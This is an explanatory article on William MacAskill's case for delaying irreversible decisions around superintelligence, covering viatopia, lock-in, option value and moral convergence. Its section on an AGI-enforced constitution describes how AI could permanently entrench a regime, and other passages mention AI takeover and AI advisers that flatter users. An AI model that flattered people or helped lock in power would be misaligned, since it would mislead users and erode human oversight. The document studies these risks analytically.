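# Keeping humanity's options open: delaying irreversible decisions to reach a good long-term future

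## What the recommendation says and what it is meant to achieve

As a strategy for the long-term future, keeping humanity's options open means delaying irreversible choices until people better understand what they are choosing. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends it for the years in which AI may reach superintelligence, far exceeding the best humans in every domain. MacAskill works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies this transition, and worries that the change will bring several such choices before anyone is ready to make them.

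One irreversible decision is who should own other star systems. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) and co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that settlement beyond the solar system looks feasible and even likely, and that the first wave of settlers could take essentially all the resources that civilisation will ever have. Any rule for sharing them will look catastrophic on some moral view. If they go to whoever arrives first, a tiny number of owners may end up with nearly everything. Dividing them equally among everyone alive would give a great deal to people who have no use for it or would do harm with it. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos to stay an untouched reserve, but anyone who prefers a planet of flourishing lives to a barren rock would see that as a waste.

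MacAskill advises leaving the question open for now. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he suggested banning settlement outside the solar system before 2100. He granted that such a ban is itself a big decision. He calls it "lock-out" because it is meant to stop anyone from deciding the larger question early.

### Surviving and flourishing

The advice comes from *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025. In it, MacAskill distinguishes two ways of improving the long-run future. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for instance through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be, on average, if humanity does avoid such a loss, as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future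 is the product of the two.

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, figures he says are close to his own views.

| | Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Best feasible future on survival | 80% | 100% | 80% |

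If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential value, ending all risk of catastrophe gains 2 percentage points of expected value. Making a surviving future as good as possible gains 72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs, rising to 361 if the chance of survival is 95% and the future's value is 5%, and to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%.

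These ratios measure how much room for improvement there is, but not how much of it a given amount of effort could achieve. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his own perspective, and he concludes only that work on flourishing is comparable in priority to work on survival. Still, the arithmetic shows why someone who cares about the long run would worry about a hasty division of the stars. It could hold the second factor near 10% permanently without killing anyone or changing the first factor from 80%.

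### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

The 10% figure needs defending because a rich and peaceful civilisation sounds like a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill address this in "No Easy Eutopia", the second essay in the series. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a near-best future, or eutopia, as one with at least 90% of that value. They argue that a "common-sense utopia" could still fall far short of eutopia, even with a hundred billion happy and free people alive at any time, no war, nature restored, and very little suffering among animals or digital minds.

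MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how far a future falls short of the best feasible one by comparing it with a gamble. A future has 10% of the best one's value if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many readers will balk at giving the common-sense utopia a low score on this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitive, and add that hoping for such a gamble is different from having the right to choose it on everyone's behalf.

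The argument for delay begins with history. Most people since the rise of agriculture have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often the wrong was not obvious even to the victims. A future society could also fail to recognise its own wrongs. It might own digital minds as property when they deserve better. Or it might give them full voting rights and, as they quickly came to outnumber everyone else, lose whatever was distinctively worth keeping in human values. It might fill the galaxy with beings in constant bliss who have no friendships and understand nothing. That outcome would be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but close to worthless on some other accounts of a good life.

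A single error can do this much damage if value is a product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of four factors: happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. The product is about 0.66. If the last score falls to 0.1, the average drops only from 0.9 to 0.7, but the product drops to about 0.07. Many small shortfalls can also greatly reduce the total. Ten factors at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, as Brobin (2026) points out in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*.

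Moorhouse and MacAskill run a version with five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which stands in for the best feasible one, scores about 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, roughly 7% as much.

All of this depends on multiplying the factors, and the model itself is no evidence that value works that way. If the factors were added instead, the society that mistreats its digital minds would lose only about a fifth of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw an analogy with individual lives, where someone for whom everything goes well except for severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best. That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the model's, because a median life is far from worthless. Their more technical argument is stronger. On views where value grows in proportion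 to resources, as in total utilitarianism, a future even half as good as the best must put almost all available resources to one very specific use, and few societies would do that by accident. They don't claim to have ruled out every less demanding view.

If only a narrow range of futures would be good, a permanent choice based on today's values will probably not lead to one of them. But it doesn't follow that people who choose later would do better.

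### Keeping options open and steering

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill divides most of his proposals between two aims. "Keeping our options open" means delaying events that could force civilisation onto one trajectory. Under this aim, he proposes preventing autocracy after the arrival of AGI (AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can), postponing claims in space, giving new global arrangements an expiry date, and slowing the burst of progress that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI. "Steering our trajectory" means making the trajectory better if something pushes civilisation onto one anyway. Examples are good governance for whatever project builds superintelligence, and training AI to have good values as well as to accept human control.

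Steering and delaying overlap in space governance, since a treaty can try to divide the stars well or postpone dividing them. Steering requires a view about which outcomes are better, while delaying requires knowing that a choice is hard to undo and that nobody yet knows the right answer. Other proposals serve both aims, such as using AI to help people deliberate. Without such help, people might learn nothing during a delay.

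MacAskill warns that he has not vetted the ideas on the list deeply, and he expects many to prove "misguided or even net-negative" on closer study. Some may also conflict with reducing the risk of extinction.

### Viatopia

A society that delays irreversible decisions still has to choose what to do in the meantime. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) suggests aiming for "viatopia", from the Latin for "by way of" and the Greek for "place". This is an intermediate stage at which society is already "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like.

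A footnote precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An "outcome" is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks that a good world reached through a dictator's coup is not a good outcome can count the coup against it.

On the illustrative figures above, the present world has an expected value of 8%, and ending every risk of catastrophe would raise it only to 10%. If the chance of survival stayed at 80%, a future in which we survive would have to be worth 62.5% of the best one for the world to pass the test. The test is looser than "on track" sounds. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would just pass. So would one guaranteed a future exactly half as good as the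 best, though it could never reach a near-best one.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older ways of thinking. Utopians work out the ideal society and aim for it, and their descendants have usually found the result abhorrent. The second approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, with no grand destination. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees much to like in it, but thinks it gives no way to rank problems when many huge ones arise at once.

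When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether viatopia was vacuous, MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought and "not the most substantive thing", but he said it differs in practice from other approaches. A utopian might build a favourite moral theory into a superintelligent AI and hand over control. A piecemeal reformer, who looks only at present evils such as disease and poverty, might race to build the AI that could end them. A person aiming for viatopia would accept slower cures in return for a lower chance of getting stuck in a bad future. The contrast with the piecemeal reformer is not perfectly clear, because an AI takeover in the next few years would also be an urgent problem. MacAskill replied that piecemeal thinking gives no grounds for ranking that risk above the others.

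Viatopia generalises an earlier idea, the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the first public statements of that idea, including two interviews that MacAskill gave in 2018. Humanity would first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then work out what is actually valuable before settling the stars or building civilisation in any one particular way. MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient, very capable AIs to figure out what is right and then do it, even though he was sympathetic to the view that moral questions have objective answers. Toby Ord proposed centuries or more for the reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill once spoke of a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia could look like, and no longer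 assumes that it must last long.

### Where optionality fits

MacAskill provisionally lists the features of a viatopia. Some are adapted from John Rawls's "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. The other features are conditions that help a society guide its future well. They include optionality (a wide variety of futures remain possible), people's willingness to reflect on their values, and forms of debate in which better arguments win over time.

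Open options are valuable because of what people may do with them, so having many is neither necessary nor sufficient for viatopia. A society that has bound itself irreversibly to a path worth 70% of the best feasible future has few options left, but it passes the 50% test. Another society still has every future open to it, but is so reckless that it has a 90% chance of ending up with a worthless one. Even if the remaining 10% leads to the best feasible future, the society's expected value is only 10% of that best future, so it fails the test.

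The list also requires enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements, which works against openness. MacAskill's model for this stability is the United States Constitution, which fixed a procedure for free debate and later amendment but left much of the result undecided. In the interview, he said that one question a theory of viatopia still has to answer is when to make major decisions, and he noted some arguments for making very large ones early.

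### Is viatopia any easier to describe than utopia?

The day after the viatopia essay appeared, David Mathers objected in the comments. He asked why people who are bad at saying what utopia would look like should be expected to be better at saying what viatopia would look like. If they are just as bad at it, he argued, switching the goal from utopia to viatopia is useless or worse.

MacAskill argues that people can often recognise a good waystation without knowing the destination. A teenager with no career plan can see that an education will help, and travellers lost in the wilderness know to head for higher ground. But people know these things from experience, because earlier generations of teenagers have gone through education and people have seen the view from a hill. Nobody has seen a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence, so there is no record of which intermediate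 societies turned out well.

The 50% threshold makes the difficulty worse. Applying it requires estimating how a society's prospects compare with the best feasible outcome, which is close to the knowledge MacAskill hoped to do without. Some items on the list have a similar problem. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

Mathers also noticed that the list leaves out the concentration of power. MacAskill had warned of that danger in 2025, and in the April 2026 interview he put the distribution of power first among his questions, so he seems to have left it off the list rather than overlooked it. The omission still slightly supports Mathers's argument, because a short description of viatopia left out something its author considered central.

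The objection is much weaker against simple comparisons. Someone with no idea what the best society would do with the stars can still see that giving them all to one company would make a mistake harder to correct. This judgement about reversibility requires no ranking of final outcomes. The case for delaying a particular choice can rest on such judgements and some reason to expect that later decision-makers will choose better. A full blueprint for viatopia would need much more, and MacAskill has not yet offered one.

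## How advanced AI could fix the future early

Postponing a decision matters to the long-run future only if the decision would otherwise have lasted. Many people think the effects of almost every action "wash out", meaning that after some date the action makes no predictable difference to how well things go. Extinction is the usual exception, because a species that dies out does not come back. If both claims are right, working on survival is the only way to predictably improve the distant future.

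Hutchinson (2026) reports a strong intuition of this kind in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* and points to the many people who tried to cause lasting change and failed. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* and makes no exception for extinction. He argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now.

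In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth *Better Futures* essay, MacAskill replies that he doubts extinction is so special. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the cosmos. That leaves roughly a one in four chance that it stays empty. So anyone who has no idea which of these civilisations would be best should cut their estimate of the long-run value of preventing extinction by about three-quarters.

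An AI takeover is even less like the usual exception, because the AIs would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling that a long-run disaster means judging one civilisation worse than another. MacAskill sees no good reason to allow that judgement while refusing to compare different human-run futures.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

An effect escapes the wash-out objection only if it could easily have failed to happen, will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect civilisation to be even in the very distant future. MacAskill calls this combination persistent path-dependence.

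The hardest part is predicting whether a lasting effect will be good or bad. Rulers who never die might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes for thousands of years. But we can argue for delay without judging every outcome, as long as we have some reason to expect better choices later.

The more familiar term is "lock-in". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Extinction meets this definition, as does the departure of many independent groups of space settlers in different directions, if it ends any hope of global coordination. Lock-in need not be a mistake, since the definition also covers a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely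 to change its mind.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are "almost impossible to change". MacAskill thinks this emphasis on impossibility leaves out some of the central cases, such as a ruling group that could change course but never does. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", partly for this reason and partly because no sharp line separates lock-in from smaller lasting effects. For example, either the United States or China might dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. Even if the dominant country's government later changed beyond recognition, which country had become dominant could still affect how good the distant future is.

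### An AGI-enforced constitution

Suppose that after AGI arrives one country, company or alliance dominates the world, and wants its constitution to hold forever. MacAskill, condensing the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how it could go about this:

1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means of enforcement. It could run the country itself, or settle disputes for military and police robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
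3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that successors which have gone on learning still have the same goals.

Judges today have to guess what the people who wrote a constitution would have thought about cases they never imagined. Reloading the original AGI would be like being able to ask Madison and Hamilton directly.

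Storing the copies is relatively easy, because if random damage strikes each copy independently, the chance that it corrupts most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Keeping the goals stable is harder, because an AGI must learn about a changing world to apply old rules to it, and learning might shift its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running many copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order, and having them compare their conclusions. If some argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could shield them from it, or even halt progress in philosophy. A set of values could then survive for millions of years even if careful thought would show it to be incoherent.

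In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms and nations outlive their members and still change, and so does software. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on long life alone. But reloading an unaltered copy of an AGI would allow its successors to be checked against the original, and a firm has no such copy of its founder to consult. The check depends on how well the original was aligned, because a flawed original would approve successors with the same flaw.

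Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about alignment and drifting goals than about storing values or fending off threats. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and new technology would have little left to learn. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. These claims are about whether such stability is feasible, and much less about whether anyone would choose it.

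A more limited version is possible without world domination. A single country could bind itself in the same way, and rival countries could sign a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

### More control and less disruption

Ending ageing or copying minds into computers could also give people more control over the distant future. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence that death limits tyranny is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose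 power for reasons other than ageing, and immortality would matter mainly once those reasons had also been removed.

Rulers could also pass on their values by designing their successors. Most new beings after AGI will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed never to rebel. Values could persist even without a dictator if each generation gave the next its own moral views. Science is said to advance as older scientists die and new ones replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may also depend on newcomers who think differently.

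People may eventually be able to edit their own minds as well. A religious zealot could choose to be permanently certain of a doctrine, whatever evidence turned up later. People would also resist changing some preferences because of what those preferences include. For example, someone might want both to obey a certain teacher and never to lose that desire.

A regime's control lasts longer if fewer things disrupt it. New technology has often upset the existing order, as when printing helped to spread Protestantism. Such shocks would stop at "technological maturity", when people have invented every major technology possible. Well before then, better forecasting could help rulers avoid many blunders and natural disasters. AI soldiers and officials that reliably shared the regime's goals would also remove the danger of a coup by its own supporters.

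Foreign rivals are another source of disruption. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would face no foreign armies. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would be unlikely to reflect and give up power, because nobody could force a dictator to answer opposing arguments, and the people who seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

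Even without a single ruler, rivals could hold their positions indefinitely if defence became permanently much easier than attack. MacAskill considers it more likely than not that star systems would give defenders a lasting advantage, unlike the temporary one that castles and trenches gave. An attacker would have to cross many light-years, probably in plain view, with information about its targets that was years out of date. A defender could surround its system with dust, which is extremely destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light. The first division of the stars could then permanently settle who owns them, although ideas could still spread between the owners.

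Space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Hutchinson expected later, faster probes to overtake the first ones, but granted that a big speed-up in technology might change this, since spacecraft already travelling at close to the speed of light would be hard to overtake.

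### Lock-in escape velocity

Nobody needs all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years. During that time it makes itself very likely to hold power for another 20, and then uses those 20 years to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

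The idea has a simple mathematical form. If *h(t)* is the rate at which the government risks losing power at time *t*, its chance of still ruling at time *T* is

*S(T)* = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h(t)* d*t*).

The government has some chance of ruling forever only if its risk of losing power, added up over all future time, is finite. Making each term twice as long as the last isn't enough if the risk stays at 10% per term. The government would have a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, or about 10,000 years, but only a 6% chance of lasting 27 terms, or about 1.3 billion years, and the chance would keep shrinking towards zero. If the risk per term also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of ruling forever would be about 81%.

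This is also where MacAskill and Schwitzgebel disagree. Schwitzgebel supposes, generously in his view, that after the next 10,000 years an effect has a 1% chance of washing out in each million years. On that assumption, its chance of lasting a billion years is still only about 0.004%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes a constant risk, whereas escape velocity requires the risk to keep falling.

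The last chance to keep options open may therefore come before anyone can build a permanent regime. A government that secures its power for ten years with today's tools has not locked in anything, but if AGI arrives in the ninth year, that government will be in charge when lasting control becomes possible, and its rivals may already have lost the means to stop it. MacAskill thinks escape velocity is probably achievable now. He suggests that the American founders may have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then preserve the founders' liberal values.

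Such a process could begin without any plan to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group can start before it has all the technology and money it would need, and before it has decided which values to preserve. AGI could also cause so much upheaval within a few years that leaders would want far more stability just to live out their lives in safety. Measures taken for that purpose, such as surveillance against biological weapons, would make it easier to stay in control for longer.

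### How likely this is, and what it depends on

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, given what people know. Suppose an observer today sees even odds between a worthless future and the best one. If events by 2100 move those odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction, the variance has fallen by a third. Much would therefore still be undecided in 2100. The estimate is MacAskill's judgement, not the output of a model. It does not measure how much people can influence, because variance also falls when they learn about things they could never have changed.

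In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated an under 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He gave an over 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He added that this second figure should be lower for effects whose value is predictable, but did not say by how much.

History seems to be evidence against this, because no regime or ideology has ever stopped the world from changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but not that it will. A stronger argument is that if regimes fell through death, invasion, rebellion and new technology, and AI could remove each of these causes, then past instability is weak evidence about the future, though there may be other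 causes that nobody has listed. Hutchinson also observes that new technology has often shifted the balance of power, and that AI will bring a lot of it very quickly. Control may therefore be hardest to keep during the transition.

The mechanisms do not all rest on the same assumptions.

| Mechanism | Reliable alignment | Intelligence explosion | Dominant power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced constitution | Essential | Makes it likely sooner | Needed only for worldwide reach |
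| People who do not die | Not needed for biological life extension | Makes it likely sooner | Not needed, but they must keep their power |
| Designed beings | Essential if they are AIs | Makes them likely sooner | Not needed |
| Self-modification | Not needed, but requires similar control over minds | Makes it likely sooner | Not needed |
| Technological maturity | Not needed | Probably essential this century | Not needed |
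| Global concentration of power | Needed if AIs replace soldiers and officials | Makes it much more likely | Is itself the mechanism |
| Lasting defence in space | Needed if AIs run the settlements | Probably essential this century | Not needed |

Finnveden and colleagues think that a failure of alignment would more likely lead to rule by misaligned AIs than keep the future open. Without an intelligence explosion, most of the mechanisms could still arrive, but more slowly, so people could see them coming and respond. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an August 2025 summary of the essay, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

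An intelligence explosion could also produce the dominant power, because a small lead might quickly grow into a decisive one. Hanson doubts that any single group would pull so far ahead. He worries more that a central authority set up to restrain competition and protect a long reflection could itself freeze values.

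## When waiting is worth its cost

Even if AI could soon make some choices permanent, people may have good reasons not to delay them. While they wait, they go without the benefits of choosing, and someone less careful may choose first. Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem since the 1970s.

### Option value

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. If it builds the dam and later learns that the valley was worth more untouched, it can't get the valley back, whereas if it waits, it can still build later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that in such decisions, a planner who expects to learn more should give extra weight to preservation, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A project can therefore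 be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs.

Economists call the extra weight "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how it relates to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment, in which a firm gains from being able to postpone spending that it can't recover.

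Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead. That assumption may not hold for some questions about life after AGI. People might find out how humans and digital minds can share a society only by trying it, in which case a small, reversible trial would teach them more than waiting.

An example invented for this reference shows the trade-off. A civilisation must choose between two irreversible policies, such as two ways of dividing the stars, and on present knowledge each is equally likely to be right. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 10, so choosing now is worth 55. If the civilisation waits and is free to choose later, it chooses correctly with probability *q*. But with probability *r*, someone else imposes the bad outcome first. Waiting is then worth

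(1 − *r*)(100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)) + 10*r* = 10 + 90*q*(1 − *r*).

This is more than 55 when *r* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*).

| Chance of choosing well later (*q*) | Waiting pays if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 0.6 | about 17% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% |

The condition doesn't depend on the values 100 and 10, only on whether waiting makes the right policy more likely in the end. If people would choose correctly today with probability *p* instead of one half, waiting is better when *r* is below 1 − *p*/*q*. MacAskill thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, which suggests a very low *p*. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 10%, waiting is better at any *r* below 50%, even though people who wait will probably still choose wrongly. Someone who is pessimistic about later deliberation may therefore still have good reason to delay if they are more pessimistic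 about choosing now.

The example leaves out the benefits that people lose during the delay, such as earlier cures for disease. With *q* at 0.8 and *r* at 20%, waiting is worth 67.6, so it is the better choice only if those lost benefits are worth less than 12.6. The example assumes that anyone who acts first imposes the bad outcome, which understates the value of waiting. It also assumes that no outcome is worth less than 10, which may overstate it. Finally, it treats *q* and *r* as fixed, although both depend on how long people wait.

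### Would people choose better later?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would reach a near-best future by aiming at it. A narrow target can be easy to hit on purpose. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because people design them to fly. In the most demanding route they consider, most people with power reach the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. These people must want whatever is best, even if it differs from what they now believe is best. Someone who fights poverty, and would continue even after learning that another cause mattered more, doesn't have this motive.

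Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that today's moral agreement is strong evidence of future agreement. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these help with almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences both want to cure disease. With far better technology, they might disagree, because the hedonist might want to create beings in constant bliss with hardly any preferences. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so moral views that are close now could end up far apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot at slightly different angles are close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles.

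Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Much of it happened because the victims of injustice campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign for themselves, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

Superintelligent advisers would clear up many factual mistakes and bad inferences, which may account for a lot of moral disagreement. But politicians usually pick advisers who share their worldview, and people could similarly ask an AI how best to serve their religion without asking whether it is true. Great wealth would not necessarily make people altruistic either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

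Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, the truth may seem so alien that people avoid learning it or refuse to act on it. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to converge on the same ones. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would need to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

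This is a good argument against expecting near-universal agreement, but the case for delay requires much less. Later choices could be better than today's just because people no longer made certain factual errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for acting mostly as if humans, AIs and aliens would broadly converge, because the future would then be worth more and there would be more to gain by improving it. If they are right, a planner should give extra weight to the possibility that *q* is high.

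Wei Dai objects to MacAskill's viatopia essay on the grounds that people disagree about which arguments are better. There is no agreed method of reflection that could settle such disagreements, which raises a more basic doubt about whether deliberation would improve people's choices at all. Dai thinks the vast majority of people lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI will either make this worse or not help enough. Solving the problem would seem to need a breakthrough in "metaphilosophy", the study of how to do philosophy, that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. Dai adds that people often use moral views to compete for status, but rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their status.

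Moorhouse raised a related concern in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. An AI is much easier to train in a skill when it can learn from plenty of uncontroversial right answers, but people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might therefore learn to tell people what they want to hear.

If Dai is right, *q* could be no higher than *p*, and then any risk of being pre-empted makes waiting a mistake. Flattering advice could even push *q* below *p*. But the people who would choose today have the same defects and no better method, so Dai's objection is mainly a reason to doubt that time alone will help, and to spend some of the time working out how to reflect.

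### Bargaining without agreement

People who never agree might still make a deal, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value. For example, most people might want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The people with the correct moral view might hold as little as a millionth of all power. Superintelligence could help by finding deals people would miss and making contracts nobody can break.

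Such deals work best when groups want different things from the universe, or when the same resources can satisfy both. If one group values bliss and the other wisdom, for instance, a society of blissful and wise people could satisfy both. Deals achieve little if each group wants as much as possible of one very specific thing. For example, people who worship rival gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

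The minority with the correct view also needs enough power to have something to trade, and the majority must not ban what the minority values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, gives MDMA and psychedelics as an example of such a ban. A hedonist could argue that most rich countries have outlawed the best goods money can buy.

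Threats are a worse problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat enormous numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the animal lover gives in, fewer resources are left for anything good. If they refuse, the other person may carry out the threat. On moral views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, threats that used only a small share of all resources could destroy most of the future's value, or leave it worse than extinction. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, and lose out to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that any stable legal system could prevent this, and say they haven't looked into it deeply. In the invented example, carrying out a threat could leave a civilisation far below 10, so a high *q* alone would not justify waiting.

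MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is under 1% of its potential. He raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

### How long reflection would take

In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. By 2026, he no longer assumed that this "long reflection" must take long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges (2026) has the impression that people in the field now take seriously a reflection lasting weeks or months. He thinks this conflates learning facts with changing what one values, which he calls "becoming".

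AI can greatly speed up learning, and by deferring to systems that had repeatedly proved right, people could act on new knowledge before they understood it. Deferring can't replace becoming, in which experience and thought change what a person values. Suppose an AI simulates a woman's future reflection and predicts that she would come to value a certain crystalline structure above everything else. She doesn't value it now, and hearing the prediction won't make her start. She would first have to go through the experience and thought that lead to the change.

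A person could hand the decision to an AI, but she would have to choose whether it should follow her present values, the values she would reach by reflecting, or the moral truth, whether she liked it or not. Torges concludes that AI can act as a mentor or a friend in this process of reflection but can't replace it, and that reflection happens on the timescale of a human life.

The argument is strongest if there are no moral facts, because reflection then partly consists of making choices. Torges grants that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts if they exist, though people would still need to want to act on them. Even on his view, reflection might take decades, far less than 10,000 years. Someone whose mind ran on a fast computer might also experience a lifetime in much less calendar time.

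The risk of being pre-empted adds up the longer we wait. In the invented example, with *q* at 0.8 and a 1% risk each year, waiting is better than choosing now only if it lasts less than about 47 years. A reflection of 10,000 years would be better than choosing now only in a much safer world, where the annual risk was below about 1 in 21,000.

MacAskill proposes not fixing the length of a delay in advance. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that the country leading in AI could pause frontier development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders saw they needed more time. Or, once aligned human-level AI existed, the leading country could invite every other country to a month-long constitutional convention, which might adopt a constitution for only a year. The whole process could last thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the reflection themselves,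 or months if they were willing to defer to AI.

This lets people decide on each extension with the latest information. If another month would raise *q* from 0.70 to 0.71, the month is worth taking if the risk during it is below about 1.4%. But the people in charge must be wise enough to see that they need longer, and willing to stop. MacAskill presents the idea as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, but rulers who wanted to keep power could use the same series of extensions to do so.

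### Competition while people deliberate

Options can also disappear without anyone deciding to close them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, start farming or die, even though early farmers had more malnutrition and disease.

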